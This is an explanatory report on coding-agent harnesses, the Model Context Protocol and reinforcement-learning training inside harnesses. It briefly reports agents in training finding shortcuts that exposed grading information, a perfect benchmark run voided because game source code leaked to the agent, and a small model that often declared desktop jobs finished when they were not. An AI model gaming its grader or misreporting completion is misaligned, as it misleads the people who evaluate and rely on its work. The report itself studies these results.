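METR's 2026 comparison used much stronger models. It tested Claude Code against ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, receives the result and acts again. It also tested Codex against Triframe, METR's own more elaborate harness, in which one run of the model gives advice, several propose actions and several more rate the proposals. To see how far chance could explain the results, METR recalculated them on many random resamples of its data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples with Opus 4.5, which is almost a tie, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5% of the samples with GPT-5. Neither difference was statistically significant.

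Because Claude Code might need more tokens than the simple loop, METR repeated the test with a token budget four times as large, and the result barely changed. The test put both products at some disadvantage. People normally check in on them during a task, but METR's agents worked alone, and GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering further help when there was no user to reply. METR also used the general GPT-5, not the version that OpenAI had adapted for Codex.

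In a 2026 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Vats and Golev ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 terminal tasks, with a limit of 15 minutes per task. Success rates differed little between harnesses, but token use differed greatly.

| Harness | Success, Qwen 3.6 Plus | Success, MiniMax M2.5 | Tokens per solved task, Qwen | Tokens per solved task, MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
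| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,142 | 36,950 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% | 841,201 | 843,286 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,147,740 | 1,546,977 |

For either model, the success rates differ by at most 8 percentage points, or four tasks. OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. Vats and Golev infer that it would also cost about 40 times as much, but this is doubtful for two reasons.

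The first is how Goose counts tokens. Its totals average only about 550 to 750 tokens per turn. Yet every turn normally resends the whole conversation, and Liu and Han found that even mini-SWE-agent's instructions and tool descriptions take about 800 tokens. Goose's count may therefore omit much of the text it sends. Vats and Golev themselves list differences in accounting as one likely cause of the gap.

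The other reason is that model providers store text they have recently processed and charge less to read it again. The providers in Liu and Han's study charged between 3% and 29% of the normal input price for repeated text, which made up nearly all the input in their runs. Based on list prices, Liu and Han calculated that the most expensive harness cost 3 to 4 times as much as the cheapest with one model and less than 10% more with another.

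Liu and Han also repeated many of their runs with nothing changed, a control that most earlier comparisons lacked. Agents' scores can vary even between identical runs, and in an earlier study ten repeats of one setup gave scores up to 6 points apart. Liu and Han tested seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching the harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median. Rerunning the same harness also changed 13%, while switching the model changed 26%.

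No harness was consistently best. On the set of 445 tasks, the results ruled out a true gap of more than 5 points in eight of the twelve comparisons between pairs of harnesses. Averaged over four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, even though Claude Code sends the model about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions at every step and mini-SWE-agent sends about 800. The gaps were larger with some models. OpenCode lost 8 to 9 points with the Qwen model whose answers it cut off, but led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with a DeepSeek model on the hardest tasks.

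Harnesses with similar totals could still have different strengths. *What Compact MoE Models Reveal About Coding Harnesses* (2026) reports that two harnesses solved almost the same number of issues with a Qwen model, yet each solved dozens that the other missed. Liu and Han's repeated runs are a reason for caution about treating this as a difference in what the harnesses can do. On 12 tasks, exactly one of two harnesses succeeded in each of two runs. The same harness succeeded both times on 5 of those tasks, and the successful harness changed on 7, about what one would expect from chance.

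### Why the estimates differ

The small effects come mostly from comparisons between harnesses that already work well. ReAct and mini-SWE-agent are simple, but they let a model run commands and receive the results, and most coding tasks require little else. The large effects come from comparisons with a harness that lacks something important or does not suit the model. In METR's 2024 study, two popular open-source harnesses did noticeably worse than METR's basic one with the same model. Liu and Han cite a more extreme case, in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one.

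Lost context probably explains why ARC-AGI-3 gives such different results from coding tests. An agent repairing software leaves its work in files it can reread. In ARC-AGI-3's games, what the model has learned about the rules exists only in its reasoning and notes, so if the harness discards these, the model has to work out the rules again. In Liu and Han's coding tests, Claude Code kept the model's reasoning in the conversation and still had no consistent lead.

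A third source of large effects is tuning for particular tasks. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses for ARC-AGI-3 from three public games, then tested them on all 25. On a version of one game, TR87, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one built at Duke University. On another, BP35, it scored 0% with or without the harness. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that success with such harnesses on familiar games does not carry over to unfamiliar ones. That may be too strong, since neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the three games the researchers worked from, so the gain did carry over to an unfamiliar game, though not reliably.

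In the extreme case, the harness contains the solution. ARC Prize released one that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human moves. *Kepler* (Wu, 2026) describes a harness in which the model writes its theory of each game as a program and checks the program against what has happened so far. With it, Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 25 public games, for about $778 at list prices. This result is hard to compare with the model's official score of 30.2%, which is for a first attempt at the semi-private games in the Standard harness, because Wu developed Kepler on the public games. Wu also reports that an earlier perfect run was invalid because the games' source code had leaked to the agent.

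Tuning also helps explain why some coding leaderboards show much larger gaps than Liu and Han found. On TerminalBench-2, a test with 89 difficult terminal tasks, published scores for Opus 4.6 range from 58.0% in Claude Code to 81.8% in a harness called ForgeCode. Several teams have repeatedly tuned their harnesses on these same tasks, so their scores likely overstate how well the harnesses would do on new ones.

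Developers may also train a model to work with one particular harness, which would make other harnesses look worse. The scores of Anthropic's Opus 5.5, which Liu and Han ran in all three harnesses through Anthropic's own interface, show little sign of this. Of the 45 hardest tasks, it solved 36 or 37 in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On a larger set of easier tasks, Claude Code was about 2 points ahead of the others, a lead that could be due to chance.

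### Whether better models still need a harness

Some parts of a harness become less useful as models improve. In Fan and colleagues' study, planning and ready-made tools helped the weaker models but gave the stronger ones little or nothing beyond lower costs. Liu and Han removed the file-editing tools from Claude Code, then removed the terminal, and then used a version from a year earlier. In each case, the number of hard tasks that Opus 5 solved changed by at most one. They also cite a study of 35 successive releases of one harness. With the model fixed, the study found no significant gain in score, while token use nearly doubled.

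Memory is different, because a better model still cannot use information it no longer receives. Astra was the strongest model ARC Prize had tested at the time, yet it lost at least 36 points without its retained reasoning. Claude Fable 5.2 lost fewer points, so stronger models may be getting better at writing down what they will need later, but two models from different companies don't establish a trend.

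A stronger model can also build some of the missing parts itself. When ARC Prize gave Astra a place to run code, Astra wrote programs for each game, including a maze solver and a script that compared its predictions with what it saw. In one condition of an experiment, Wu removed the Kepler harness to measure how much it contributed, but the agents rebuilt it, which made the contribution hard to measure.

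Developers can also move a successful technique from the harness into the model or the service around it. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which began as a way for outside researchers to prompt GPT-3 and later became part of OpenAI's o1 model. It predicts that the best general ideas from harness research will follow the same path. A harness can then lose its advantage even though the technique behind that advantage is still in use. Gundlach and colleagues say future models might design their own tools and make elaborate harnesses unnecessary, but they think harnesses are more likely to stay important or become more so.

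### Automated harness search

AI agents can now do much of the work of improving a harness. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, for this. In each round, Claude Code read the code, scores and full records of earlier harnesses, looked for why they failed and wrote new versions. The system tested these and stored the results for the next round. A typical search tried about 60 harnesses and took a few hours. The model inside the harness stayed the same throughout.

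On a set of text-classification problems, the median harness reached 50.0% accuracy when the searching agent could read the detailed records, but about 35% when it saw only scores, or scores with summaries. Lee and colleagues believe that this kind of search became practical only around early 2026, when coding agents had improved enough. So although better models may need less help from harnesses themselves, they can produce better harnesses for other models.

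The size of the gain varied with the task and the comparison. On text classification, the chosen harness scored 48.6% on new examples, against 40.9% for the best human-designed harness, while adding less than a quarter as much text to the prompt. On olympiad-level mathematics, a harness that found similar solved problems raised the average score of five models by 4.7 points, but standard keyword search alone raised it by 3.4. On TerminalBench-2, Opus 4.6 scored 76.4% in the new harness and 74.7% in the hand-built one that the search started from. That difference is one or two of the 89 tasks, and Lee and colleagues used the same tasks for both the search and the final test.

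Other projects use automated search to cut costs. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026) describes a system that adapts a harness to a small model, for instance by supplying a fixed plan, removing unneeded tools and blocking endless loops. According to the paper's title, the resulting agents are 90% cheaper. *SoL-Pi* (2026) searches for harnesses that use fewer tokens without losing performance. Its final test uses tasks that were not part of the search, because earlier researchers had found only limited gains on such tasks.

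A real gain on new tasks does not show whether the harness lets a model solve problems it could never solve before or only makes it succeed more often on those it could already solve some of the time. Kim and colleagues tested this by giving models many attempts at each task and measuring pass@k, the share of tasks a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a harness only makes success more frequent, its advantage should be large at one attempt and shrink as k grows.

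This is largely what happened on LawBench, where a model predicts criminal charges from the facts of a case. Kim and colleagues used Meta-Harness to improve the harness for a 20-billion-parameter model. The model's success rate on a single attempt rose by 25 points, which put it 16 points ahead of a 120-billion-parameter model in the original harness. The larger model caught up at 11 attempts and was 4 points ahead at 64.

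With 64 attempts per task, the small model solved 53 of 100 tasks in the original harness and 56 in the improved one, gaining seven and losing four. About 21 of the 25 points it gained on a single attempt came from tasks it could already solve occasionally. The single-attempt improvement is still a substantial capability gain for someone who can run only one attempt, but it is worth much less to someone who can run many and reliably recognise a correct answer.

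The results were more favourable where the harness could help the model find new information. On the hardest tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, the best improved harness raised the share that a model solved at least once in 128 attempts from 83% to 92%. On the hardest HotpotQA questions, the improved harnesses led to at most one more question being solved in 128 attempts than the original did, although they raised the success rate on a single try. The improved harnesses did not beat the stronger alternative in the original harness on either set of hard tasks. That alternative was a larger model for HotpotQA and the same model with more reasoning for AppWorld.

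## What the Model Context Protocol changes

Through a harness, a model can use only the information and systems that the harness can access, and MCP gives the harness access to more of both.

### From connection to result

The Model Context Protocol project's own overview (2026) calls the AI application, such as Claude Code, the host. For each MCP server, the host runs a separate client, which handles the messages between them. The overview uses a weather service as its example, and an exchange with it goes like this:

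1. The client contacts the server. It can first ask which protocol versions and features the server supports, but it may skip this because every request already carries the client's own details.
2. The client asks for a list of tools, and the server returns their descriptions. The host combines the lists from all its servers and makes them available to the model.
3. A user asks about the weather in San Francisco. The model outputs a call to the tool `weather_current`, with the city as its input.
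4. The host routes the call to the weather server, which runs it.
5. The server sends back the result, and the model uses it to write an answer.

Until the version of 28 July 2026, the Model Context Protocol required each exchange to begin with a handshake that opened a session. Now any copy of a server can answer any request, so a company can spread traffic over many machines without shared storage, according to the project's release post (2026). This helps companies serve more users, but it doesn't give the model any new tools or information.

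None of these steps changes the model's weights, although a developer could later train on records of these exchanges. The model handles a tool description like any other text in its context. A model that tends to misread instructions or stop too early will also do so with MCP tools.

### 500 links or 60 implementations

Without a shared protocol, connecting 10 applications to 50 tools takes 10 × 50 = 500 custom links. With MCP, each application needs one client and each tool needs one server, for a total of 10 + 50 = 60 implementations. Adding another tool takes one more server instead of ten more links.

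The figure of 500 is an upper limit, because few people want every application connected to every tool. If they wanted only 60 of the pairings, developers would have to write as many MCP implementations as direct links, and each implementation may take more work than a link. According to the Model Context Protocol project, developers spend most of their integration time on authorisation (checking who may do what), and a common message format does not remove that work.

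MCP can still save a great deal of integration work in an open ecosystem. *A Large-Scale Dataset of MCP Implementations on GitHub* (Toeppe, Barrak and Ksontini, 2026) identified 2,297 MCP projects, including 1,962 that act as servers and 1,462 that act as clients, with many doing both. That gives nearly 2.9 million possible client-server pairings. Hardly any would be useful, but a user can try one without waiting for either developer to build the link.

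MCP let people willing to install an unofficial server connect an agent to Google Calendar months before Anthropic or OpenAI offered a ready-made tool. Stein (2026) notes in *How are AI agents used?* that somebody published such a server on 5 December 2024, ten days after Anthropic released MCP. Anthropic added its own Calendar tool to Claude in April 2025, and OpenAI added one to ChatGPT that August. The earlier access is a deployment gain, since the models could already have used a custom Calendar tool.

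### The context that tools take up

Tool descriptions take up some of the model's limited context at every step. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent needing twenty exchanges sends the whole tool catalogue twenty times. In their tests, GitHub's official server had 44 tools.

Tool descriptions can use many tokens before the agent does any work. mcp.directory's *MCP context bloat* cites a user's measurement from November 2025, in which the descriptions from seven servers took up 67,300 tokens, a third of a 200,000-token context window. In a set-up described in CNCF's *Tool descriptions are eating up all your AI tokens* (2025), saying "hello" to the agent used more than 46,000 tokens. Providers offer discounts for repeated text, but the text still takes up the same space in the window.

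Tool results take up space in the context too. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) warns that an agent with many servers can fill its context before it finishes the task. Long lists of tools also make it harder for a model to pick the right one, according to Model Context Protocol's *MCP roadmap* (August 2026). Connecting an agent to more services can therefore make it worse at using each one.

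A harness can reduce the number of tokens that tool descriptions take up by loading tools on demand. *Client best practices*, a guide for developers of MCP applications, describes a harness that fetches the full list of tools from each server but does not show it to the model. Instead, the harness gives the model a small search tool and loads a full description only when the task requires it. In the guide's example, this cuts the descriptions from about 150,000 tokens to about 2,000. That is a favourable case, with hundreds of tools available and only a few needed. According to the guide, it is reasonable to load everything at the start if there are only a handful of tools.

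Another method is to let the model call tools from a program. In Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*, the harness presents every tool as a file in a set of folders, and the model opens the files it needs and writes code that uses those tools. For example, the program can copy a document from Google Drive directly into a record in Salesforce, a customer database, so the model does not have to read the text and write it out again. Anthropic also says this method reduces token use from 150,000 to 2,000. It requires a safe place to run the code.

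Harnesses can use both methods without a change to the protocol. MCP's maintainers plan to build the first into the protocol, so that a server can offer a few tools at the start and reveal others as the conversation narrows. The July 2026 version already lets clients store tool lists, which saves repeated downloads. It also keeps the lists in a fixed order, which helps model providers recognise text they have already processed.

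### Whether access improves answers

*Help or Hurdle?* (Song, Zhong and colleagues, August 2025) reports the best-known negative result. The study tested six models on 25 existing test sets, with and without access to 30 sets of MCP tools, including web search, Wikipedia and a mathematics service. With the tools, scores fell by an average of 9.5%, with declines of 1.4% on knowledge tasks, 10.2% on reasoning and 17.0% on writing code. The amount of input text rose by a factor of 3 to 237.

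The models could do these tasks without tools. The tests included questions from school-leaving and law-school admission exams, and short programming exercises on which the models scored between 64% and 92% unaided. A web search adds little to an exercise that already contains all the necessary information, and it may bring in distracting text. Song and colleagues also instructed the models to use the tools, so the results do not show what happens when tool use is optional.

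The size of the decline is also uncertain. Song and colleagues counted only attempts in which the model called a tool. If models called tools more often on hard questions, counting only those attempts would exaggerate the harm unless the scores without tools covered the same questions. Nearly half of the decline in coding came from one model, Qwen-2.5. The individual coding scores in the paper give an average decline of about 14%, not 17.0%.

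The finding is useful to anyone thinking of connecting every available server, but it does not show that MCP lowers what the best system can do, because a user can disconnect an unhelpful server and get the old result back.

Newer tests use tasks that tools can help with. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025) tests agents on desktop tasks, such as editing a spreadsheet, that they can do either by clicking on the screen or by calling MCP tools. It found that adding the tools made most models more accurate and let them finish in fewer steps.

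*Screenshots or Tools?* (Fan, Li and colleagues, August 2026) used 309 of these jobs to compare two versions of a small Qwen model, one of which reasons before it answers. Adding the same MCP tools raised the reasoning version's score from 30.5% to 34.5% but lowered the other version's from 25.4% to 19.5%. The version that doesn't reason first ignored useful tools, invented tool names and often declared a job finished when it was not. Both changes in score were larger than the normal variation between runs.

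The breakdown by application makes it harder to tell whether the tools caused the gain or the loss. Nearly half of the reasoning model's gain came from four applications in which it never called an MCP tool. About three quarters of the other model's loss came from applications in which it called none. Fan, Li and colleagues attribute such changes to chance and to the different prompt. If the prompt was responsible, tool descriptions can affect how a model works even when it never uses the tools.

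The reasoning model called a tool in only 55 of the 309 jobs, although suitable tools existed for 230 of them. In the video player VLC, 16 of the 17 jobs had suitable tools, but neither model called one. The measured effect is therefore weak evidence of how much a model could gain if it used its tools well.

Access matters much more when the answer lies outside the model. *TogoMCP* describes an MCP server for searching life-science databases. A model with the server scored 1.82 standard deviations higher on questions about those databases than a model with no tools. The advantage remained large when the researchers removed the files that explain how the databases are organised. But this comparison measures the value of access to the databases, and a custom connection to the same data might have helped just as much.

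Models given the same tools differ widely in how well they use them. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,000 tasks that require information from real MCP servers. Nearly all the tasks need at least two servers, and the instructions do not name the tools. The best model, Meta's Muse Spark, passed 82.2% of the tasks, while the weakest passed 40.2%.

Bandi and colleagues attributed 63.3% of the failures in that test to problems other than bad tool calls, such as misunderstanding the task, stopping too early or drawing the wrong conclusion from the results. In 40.1% of its failures, OpenAI's o3 Pro never called a tool, even though the task required outside information. MCP can supply the missing facts, but the model still has to request them and use them correctly.

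### When access makes a task possible

A model whose training ended months ago cannot report today's temperature in San Francisco on its own, but even a weak model can do so with a weather tool. The tool adds capability only if nobody could already get the same result from that model at the same running cost.

Agents can often use an outside service without MCP. Alier Forment and colleagues tested seven harnesses on a GitHub task that included finding an issue, changing a file and submitting the change for review. Two of the harnesses cannot use MCP, but they completed every run with GitHub's ordinary command-line program. The language models had already learned to use such programs from their training data.

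The two harnesses without MCP support were also 5 to 28 times cheaper than the others. No harness had an MCP server attached in the runs compared, so the difference came from the harnesses themselves and does not show that MCP is expensive. When Alier Forment and colleagues compared MCP with the command line inside the same harness, MCP used 0.43 to 29 times as much input as the command line. Failures were equally common with both. The study covers a single job and does not apply to services that have no command-line program.

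Where a service has an ordinary programming interface, as Slack does, MCP saves only the work of writing a custom tool. This is also a deployment gain, though it can be a very large one. People are unlikely to write custom connections to five services for a task that takes an afternoon, so many useful combinations of services may exist only because MCP servers were ready to install.

Access raises capability when it opens a system that software could not reach before. Suppose a hospital sets up an MCP server for a database of bed records that outside programs could not query. An agent could then plan admissions using current records, which no outside expert could have arranged. The hospital's decision to give access makes this possible, and the hospital could have used another kind of connection. MCP contributes to the gain only if it made the hospital more willing to open the database. Agents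 that operate a screen make such cases rarer, because they can already use many programs built only for people.

MCP could also raise capability by making tasks that are already possible more reliable or cheaper. The small reasoning model in the desktop tests gained 4 points while its input per job rose by only about 8%. This is the clearest sign of such a gain in these studies, but the evidence is weak because nearly half of the gain came from applications where the model called no MCP tools.

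### Adoption and use

In July 2026, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software development kits, the code libraries programmers use to build clients and servers. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), published the same day, put the figure at over 400 million, four times the level at the start of the year. These are not user counts, because a single developer or automated system can download the same library many times.

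There is less public information about how often agents use the servers. Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, reported in the July release post that agents now make nearly 20% of its customers' interactive queries each month. This figure measures use more directly than a download count does, but a company quoted in a release post is unlikely to be typical.

Anthropic no longer runs the protocol alone. According to the Model Context Protocol blog, it donated MCP in late 2025 to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, to make the protocol's governance independent of any one vendor. Working groups develop proposals, and the Core Maintainers help decide which ones to accept. In November 2026, the project announced that it would normally publish two versions a year, with the next due on 30 March 2027. Other companies also contribute features, such as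 an extension for long-running jobs from Amazon's cloud business.

Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, has published the most detailed survey of the tools people have connected through MCP. It covers 177,436 tools on 19,388 public MCP servers created between November 2024 and February 2026. About 4,900 of the tools existed in January 2025. Over the following 13 months, monthly server downloads rose from about 80,000 to 14 million. Stein proposes this kind of survey as a way for governments to monitor agents.

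Stein used a language model to sort the tools into those that read information, those that help with reasoning and those that act, for instance by editing a file or sending an email. Action tools' share of downloads rose from 27% to 65% over 16 months. Much of the later growth came from general tools for operating a browser or computer. Servers for software development and other IT work accounted for 90% of downloads. Outside software, the number of servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

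Stein could match only 3,854 of the servers to download figures, which count installations rather than tool calls. The figures leave out servers that companies run remotely and many of the ready-made connections in products such as Claude. Stein also had to count each installation as one use of every tool on the server. A browser server with many tools for clicking and typing therefore raises the share of action tools, even if agents only read web pages with it. The trend is good evidence that developers are installing servers that can act, but not that agents' actions have grown at the same rate.

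AI agents now help build many of the servers. The share of new servers with signs of AI assistance in their first month rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. Claude accounted for 69% of the AI-assisted servers. Stein looked for traces such as an AI co-author credit or a settings file for a coding agent. This method misses AI help that left no such trace. It also counts a server as AI-assisted on the basis of a single trace, so the figures do not measure how much of the code an AI wrote.

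If agents have made servers much easier to build, Claude Code has probably helped MCP spread. It could also make MCP less necessary, because an agent that can write a reliable connection whenever it needs one reduces the work of building the 500 custom links as well as the 60 MCP implementations. Stein notes that agents may then publish fewer tools, because they can make their own for each task.

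## Training models inside harnesses and on MCP servers

Developers can also use harnesses and MCP servers to train a model's next version, which changes the model's weights. If the skills it learns carry over to other harnesses and tools, software built for deployment has made the model more capable.

### One training cycle inside a harness

Claude Code can serve as a training environment without any change to its code. Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LEGO-RL*, describe a system that uses it this way, along with OpenHands and OpenCode. The system trains a model by reinforcement learning, in repeated cycles:

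1. The system picks a task, which consists of a description of a software fault, a copy of the faulty program and tests for checking the repair.
2. It starts a fresh container, an isolated environment in which the agent can run commands without affecting anything else.
3. The harness runs the model on the task as it would for a user, while a proxy between the two records exactly what the model outputs.
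4. When the attempt ends, the system runs the tests. The reward is 1 if they pass and 0 if they fail.
5. The system compares the rewards of eight attempts at the same task. It then adjusts the weights so that the outputs from successful attempts become more likely and those from failed attempts less likely.
6. The new weights go to the servers that run the model, which uses them in later attempts.

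The size of the adjustment depends on each attempt's "advantage", A = (r − r̄)/s, where r is the attempt's reward, and r̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the eight attempts' rewards. If two of the eight succeed, r̄ is 0.25 and s is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

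Tasks of the right difficulty are therefore valuable. Du and colleagues had 21,681 tasks that ran and could be graded reliably, but kept only the 2,699 that a similar model solved one to three times in four attempts. In a smaller experiment, training on a random sample of unscreened tasks brought no improvement.

The rewards must also be hard to cheat. Some agents found shortcuts that exposed grading information, so the system restricts network access and hides the program's edit history during an attempt.

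### Gains in three harnesses

Du and colleagues trained a separate copy of an open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, in each of the three harnesses, then tested each copy on SWE-bench Verified in the same harness. For comparison, they tested the next Qwen model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and KAT-Coder, which another team made by training Qwen3.6-35B-A3B further.

| Harness | Qwen3.5 before training | Qwen3.5 after training | Qwen3.6 | KAT-Coder |
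|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 64.0% | 70.4% | 67.4% | 67.0% |
| Claude Code | 62.4% | 68.2% | 63.4% | 66.8% |
| OpenCode | 57.2% | 66.6% | 60.6% | 64.8% |

Training added 6.4 points in OpenHands, 5.8 in Claude Code and 9.4 in OpenCode. In each harness, the gain was larger than the difference between the two generations of Qwen. Claude Code had the smallest gain, so a developer without access to Anthropic's product could have gained at least as much with an open-source harness.

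These gains are probably somewhat overstated. Du and colleagues tested each copy repeatedly during training and reported its highest score, which favours lucky results. Harness failures can also affect scores. In a related experiment, the team at first counted tasks lost to them as unsolved, and correcting this changed the scores by 0.6 to 5.2 points.

The model's responses also became longer after training. In OpenHands, their average total length per attempt rose from 43,500 to 90,900 tokens, so some of the improvement may come from extra computation. If so, the capability gain would be smaller with computation held fixed. In Claude Code, the length rose only from about 41,000 to 51,000 tokens, yet the score improved nearly as much.

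Some habits the model learned look useful in any harness. In OpenHands, the agent reread a file after editing it in 98.1% of attempts, up from 73.6%, and opened an average of 6.9 files before its first edit, up from 3.5. But each copy was scored only in the harness it trained in, so the scores cannot show whether these habits carry over to another harness.

### Transfer to other harnesses

KAT-Coder scored 3.4 points higher than the Qwen model it started from when both ran in Claude Code, the harness in which KAT-Coder's developers report results, but 0.4 points lower in OpenHands. Du and colleagues take this as a sign that gains in one harness may not carry over to another. However, KAT-Coder also gained 4.2 points in OpenCode, and the 0.4-point loss is only two of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

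Le, Cheng and colleagues tested transfer more directly in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (2026). They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on recorded attempts from four harnesses, then tested it in those four and in a fifth, simpler one that they had kept out of training.

They also compared two ways of calculating the advantage, one that compares an attempt only with others in the same harness and one that compares it with attempts in all four. If every attempt at a task succeeds in harness A and fails in harness B, the first method gives the model nothing to learn from. The second rewards the actions taken in A, but the model may then learn more about A's tools than about the task.

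The choice made little difference. In the four training harnesses, the average score rose by 0.48 points with the first method and 0.77 with the second. In the fifth harness, it changed by −0.03 and +0.13 points, respectively, and neither change was statistically significant. By comparison, average scores in the best and worst of the four training harnesses differed by 7.13 points.

This result is weak evidence about whether larger gains would transfer. The test in the fifth harness could reliably detect only improvements of about 0.9 points or more, and the gain in the training harnesses was smaller. Even if the whole gain had transferred, the test would probably have missed it.

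The training was also weak. The model learned from a fixed set of old attempts, whereas the model in LEGO-RL kept making new ones as it improved. Average scores in the four harnesses were only about 2% to 9%, and training barely changed how often the model searched, edited or ran tests. Le and colleagues replaced the old attempts with new ones halfway through training but saw no clear improvement.

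Le and colleagues summarise other projects that had larger effects. In one, OpenForgeRL, a model trained in a single harness gained 3.3 and 4.6 points in two harnesses it had not trained in. When the researchers added those two harnesses to the training, the gains there rose to 9.5 and 20.3 points. Training in the single harness therefore produced roughly a quarter to a third of the gain from training in all three. This is only a rough estimate, because the two models learned from different examples.

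Models trained to imitate recorded runs can depend heavily on the harness used in those runs. The Orchard project trained separate models on runs from two harnesses, mini-swe-agent and OpenHands. The models solved 53.5% to 57.9% of tasks in the harness they were trained on, but 19.0% to 28.0% in the other.

The Polar project trained a small Qwen model separately in several harnesses and tested each copy in the harness it was trained in. Scores rose 22.6 points in OpenAI's Codex but only 0.6 in Qwen Code. The model may already have been familiar with Qwen Code. If so, much of the gain in Codex could have come from learning unfamiliar tools.

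### Training the model and the harness together

The best evidence for separating general skill from familiarity comes from a system that changes the harness during training. In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*, Tang, Tao and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters while a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, improved its harness. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for recurring problems in records of the smaller model's attempts and wrote new tools and automatic reminders. The system kept a change if it raised the share of successful attempts or the share usable for training without lowering the other.

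For example, the smaller model began to run fewer tests late in training, even though it had a testing tool and reminders to use it. GPT-5.6 Sol then rewrote the tool that prepares a repair for submission so that it ran the relevant tests automatically.

Tang and colleagues compared the result with a second copy of the model, which had trained only in the plain harness. They tested both copies in both harnesses, on SWE-bench Verified and two related sets of tasks. The copies had received written hints during training but got none in the tests.

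| Model | Harness in the test | Verified | Multilingual | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Plain | 42.2% | 19.3% | 31.8% |
| Trained in the plain harness | Plain | 52.2% | 28.0% | 34.6% |
| Trained in the plain harness | Improved | 54.2% | 33.3% | 36.9% |
| Trained as the harness improved | Plain | 52.8% | 29.6% | 35.0% |
| Trained as the harness improved | Improved | 57.6% | 37.3% | 39.7% |

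On SWE-bench Verified, the model and its improved harness together gained 15.4 points. With the plain harness, the model kept 10.6 of those points, or about 70%. It kept 57% of the gain on Multilingual and 41% on Pro.

Familiarity with the tools explains only part of the loss. The improved tools also helped the copy that had never trained with them, by 2.0 to 5.3 points. The copy that had trained with them gained 2.4 to 2.8 points more than that, which is the best estimate of the effect of familiarity. In the plain harness, the copy trained with the improved tools scored slightly higher than the copy trained without them, so training with the tools did not make the model worse when they were removed.

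This was an easy test of transfer, because the improved harness extended the plain one. A harness from another company could differ much more. Tang and colleagues also trained each version only once, so differences of two or three points are uncertain.

Their work on hints shows that too much help can hold back learning. Hints that named specific code changes raised the model's success during training, but when tested without them it averaged 32.7% across the three benchmarks, compared with 35.3% for a model trained without hints. Hints that explained when and why a repair strategy works, but left the model to write the code, led to an average of 38.3%. For the same reason, a harness that does too much of the work could be a poor place to train a model.

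The share of a gain that carries over to another harness thus ranges from about a quarter in OpenForgeRL to about 70% in the best case here, depending on how different the harnesses are. Dependence on one harness may be one reason for Opus 4.5's jump on CORE-Bench Hard. Developers can reduce this dependence by training a model in several harnesses. Le and colleagues say that the developers of Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, varied the harness set-up during training.

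### Training data from public MCP servers

Developers can train models on the tools that MCP servers provide. One model can read the tool descriptions and write tasks that require the tools, and another can attempt those tasks on the live server and get real results.

Xu, Meza Soria and colleagues (*TOUCAN*, 2025) did this on a large scale. In June 2025 they collected descriptions of about 2,800 MCP servers. They kept the 495 that worked, could be reached over the internet and needed no password or access key. Five models wrote tasks for the servers' tools, and three models attempted the tasks. After automatic checks, the dataset held 1.5 million recorded runs that together used more than 2,000 tools.

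The team then trained three Qwen2.5 models to imitate about 119,000 selected examples. On BFCL V3, a test of whether models call the right functions with the right inputs, the 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 55.1% to 58.3%. The 14-billion model went from 57.7% to 65.1%, and the 32-billion model from 61.7% to 70.5%.

At least some of this skill carried over to new tools. The models also improved on MCP-Universe, a benchmark that uses 11 real MCP servers, most of which were not in the training data. But the smallest model's score on simulated customer service for a telecom company fell from 16.7% to 10.5%.

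MCP made such a dataset easier to build, but it was already possible to build one without MCP. Xu and colleagues mention ToolLLM, a 2023 dataset that covered more than 16,000 ordinary programming interfaces. Training data from public servers also has gaps. The team left out every server that required an account or key, which excluded widely used services such as GitHub and Notion.

Commercial developers also want this kind of data. Xu and colleagues cite the technical reports on two Chinese models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, as evidence that large and varied collections of tool-use runs are valuable, and they present TOUCAN as an open alternative.

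### Practice on live servers

A model can also learn by trial and error on MCP servers, much as it does in a coding harness. Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesize and Reward*, built 20 servers for this purpose, with 343 tools for services such as banking, email and travel booking. The servers record changes, so a transfer lowers an account's balance and may cause a later payment to fail. Each attempt has its own copy of the data.

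The reward gives partial credit for choosing the right tools, filling in their inputs correctly and completing the steps in order. It also discourages unnecessary calls but allows some extra ones. If the reference solution needs four calls, for example, the model can make six without a penalty. When the team removed this allowance, one model's score on BFCL's multi-turn tasks, which take several exchanges, dropped from 29.0% to 22.4%.

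Abdelaziz and colleagues trained four small models this way. They also trained copies of the models to imitate the example solutions, without trial and error. The table gives the results on the multi-turn BFCL tasks and on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service.

| Model | BFCL: before | BFCL: imitation | BFCL: trial and error | τ²-bench: before | τ²-bench: imitation | τ²-bench: trial and error |
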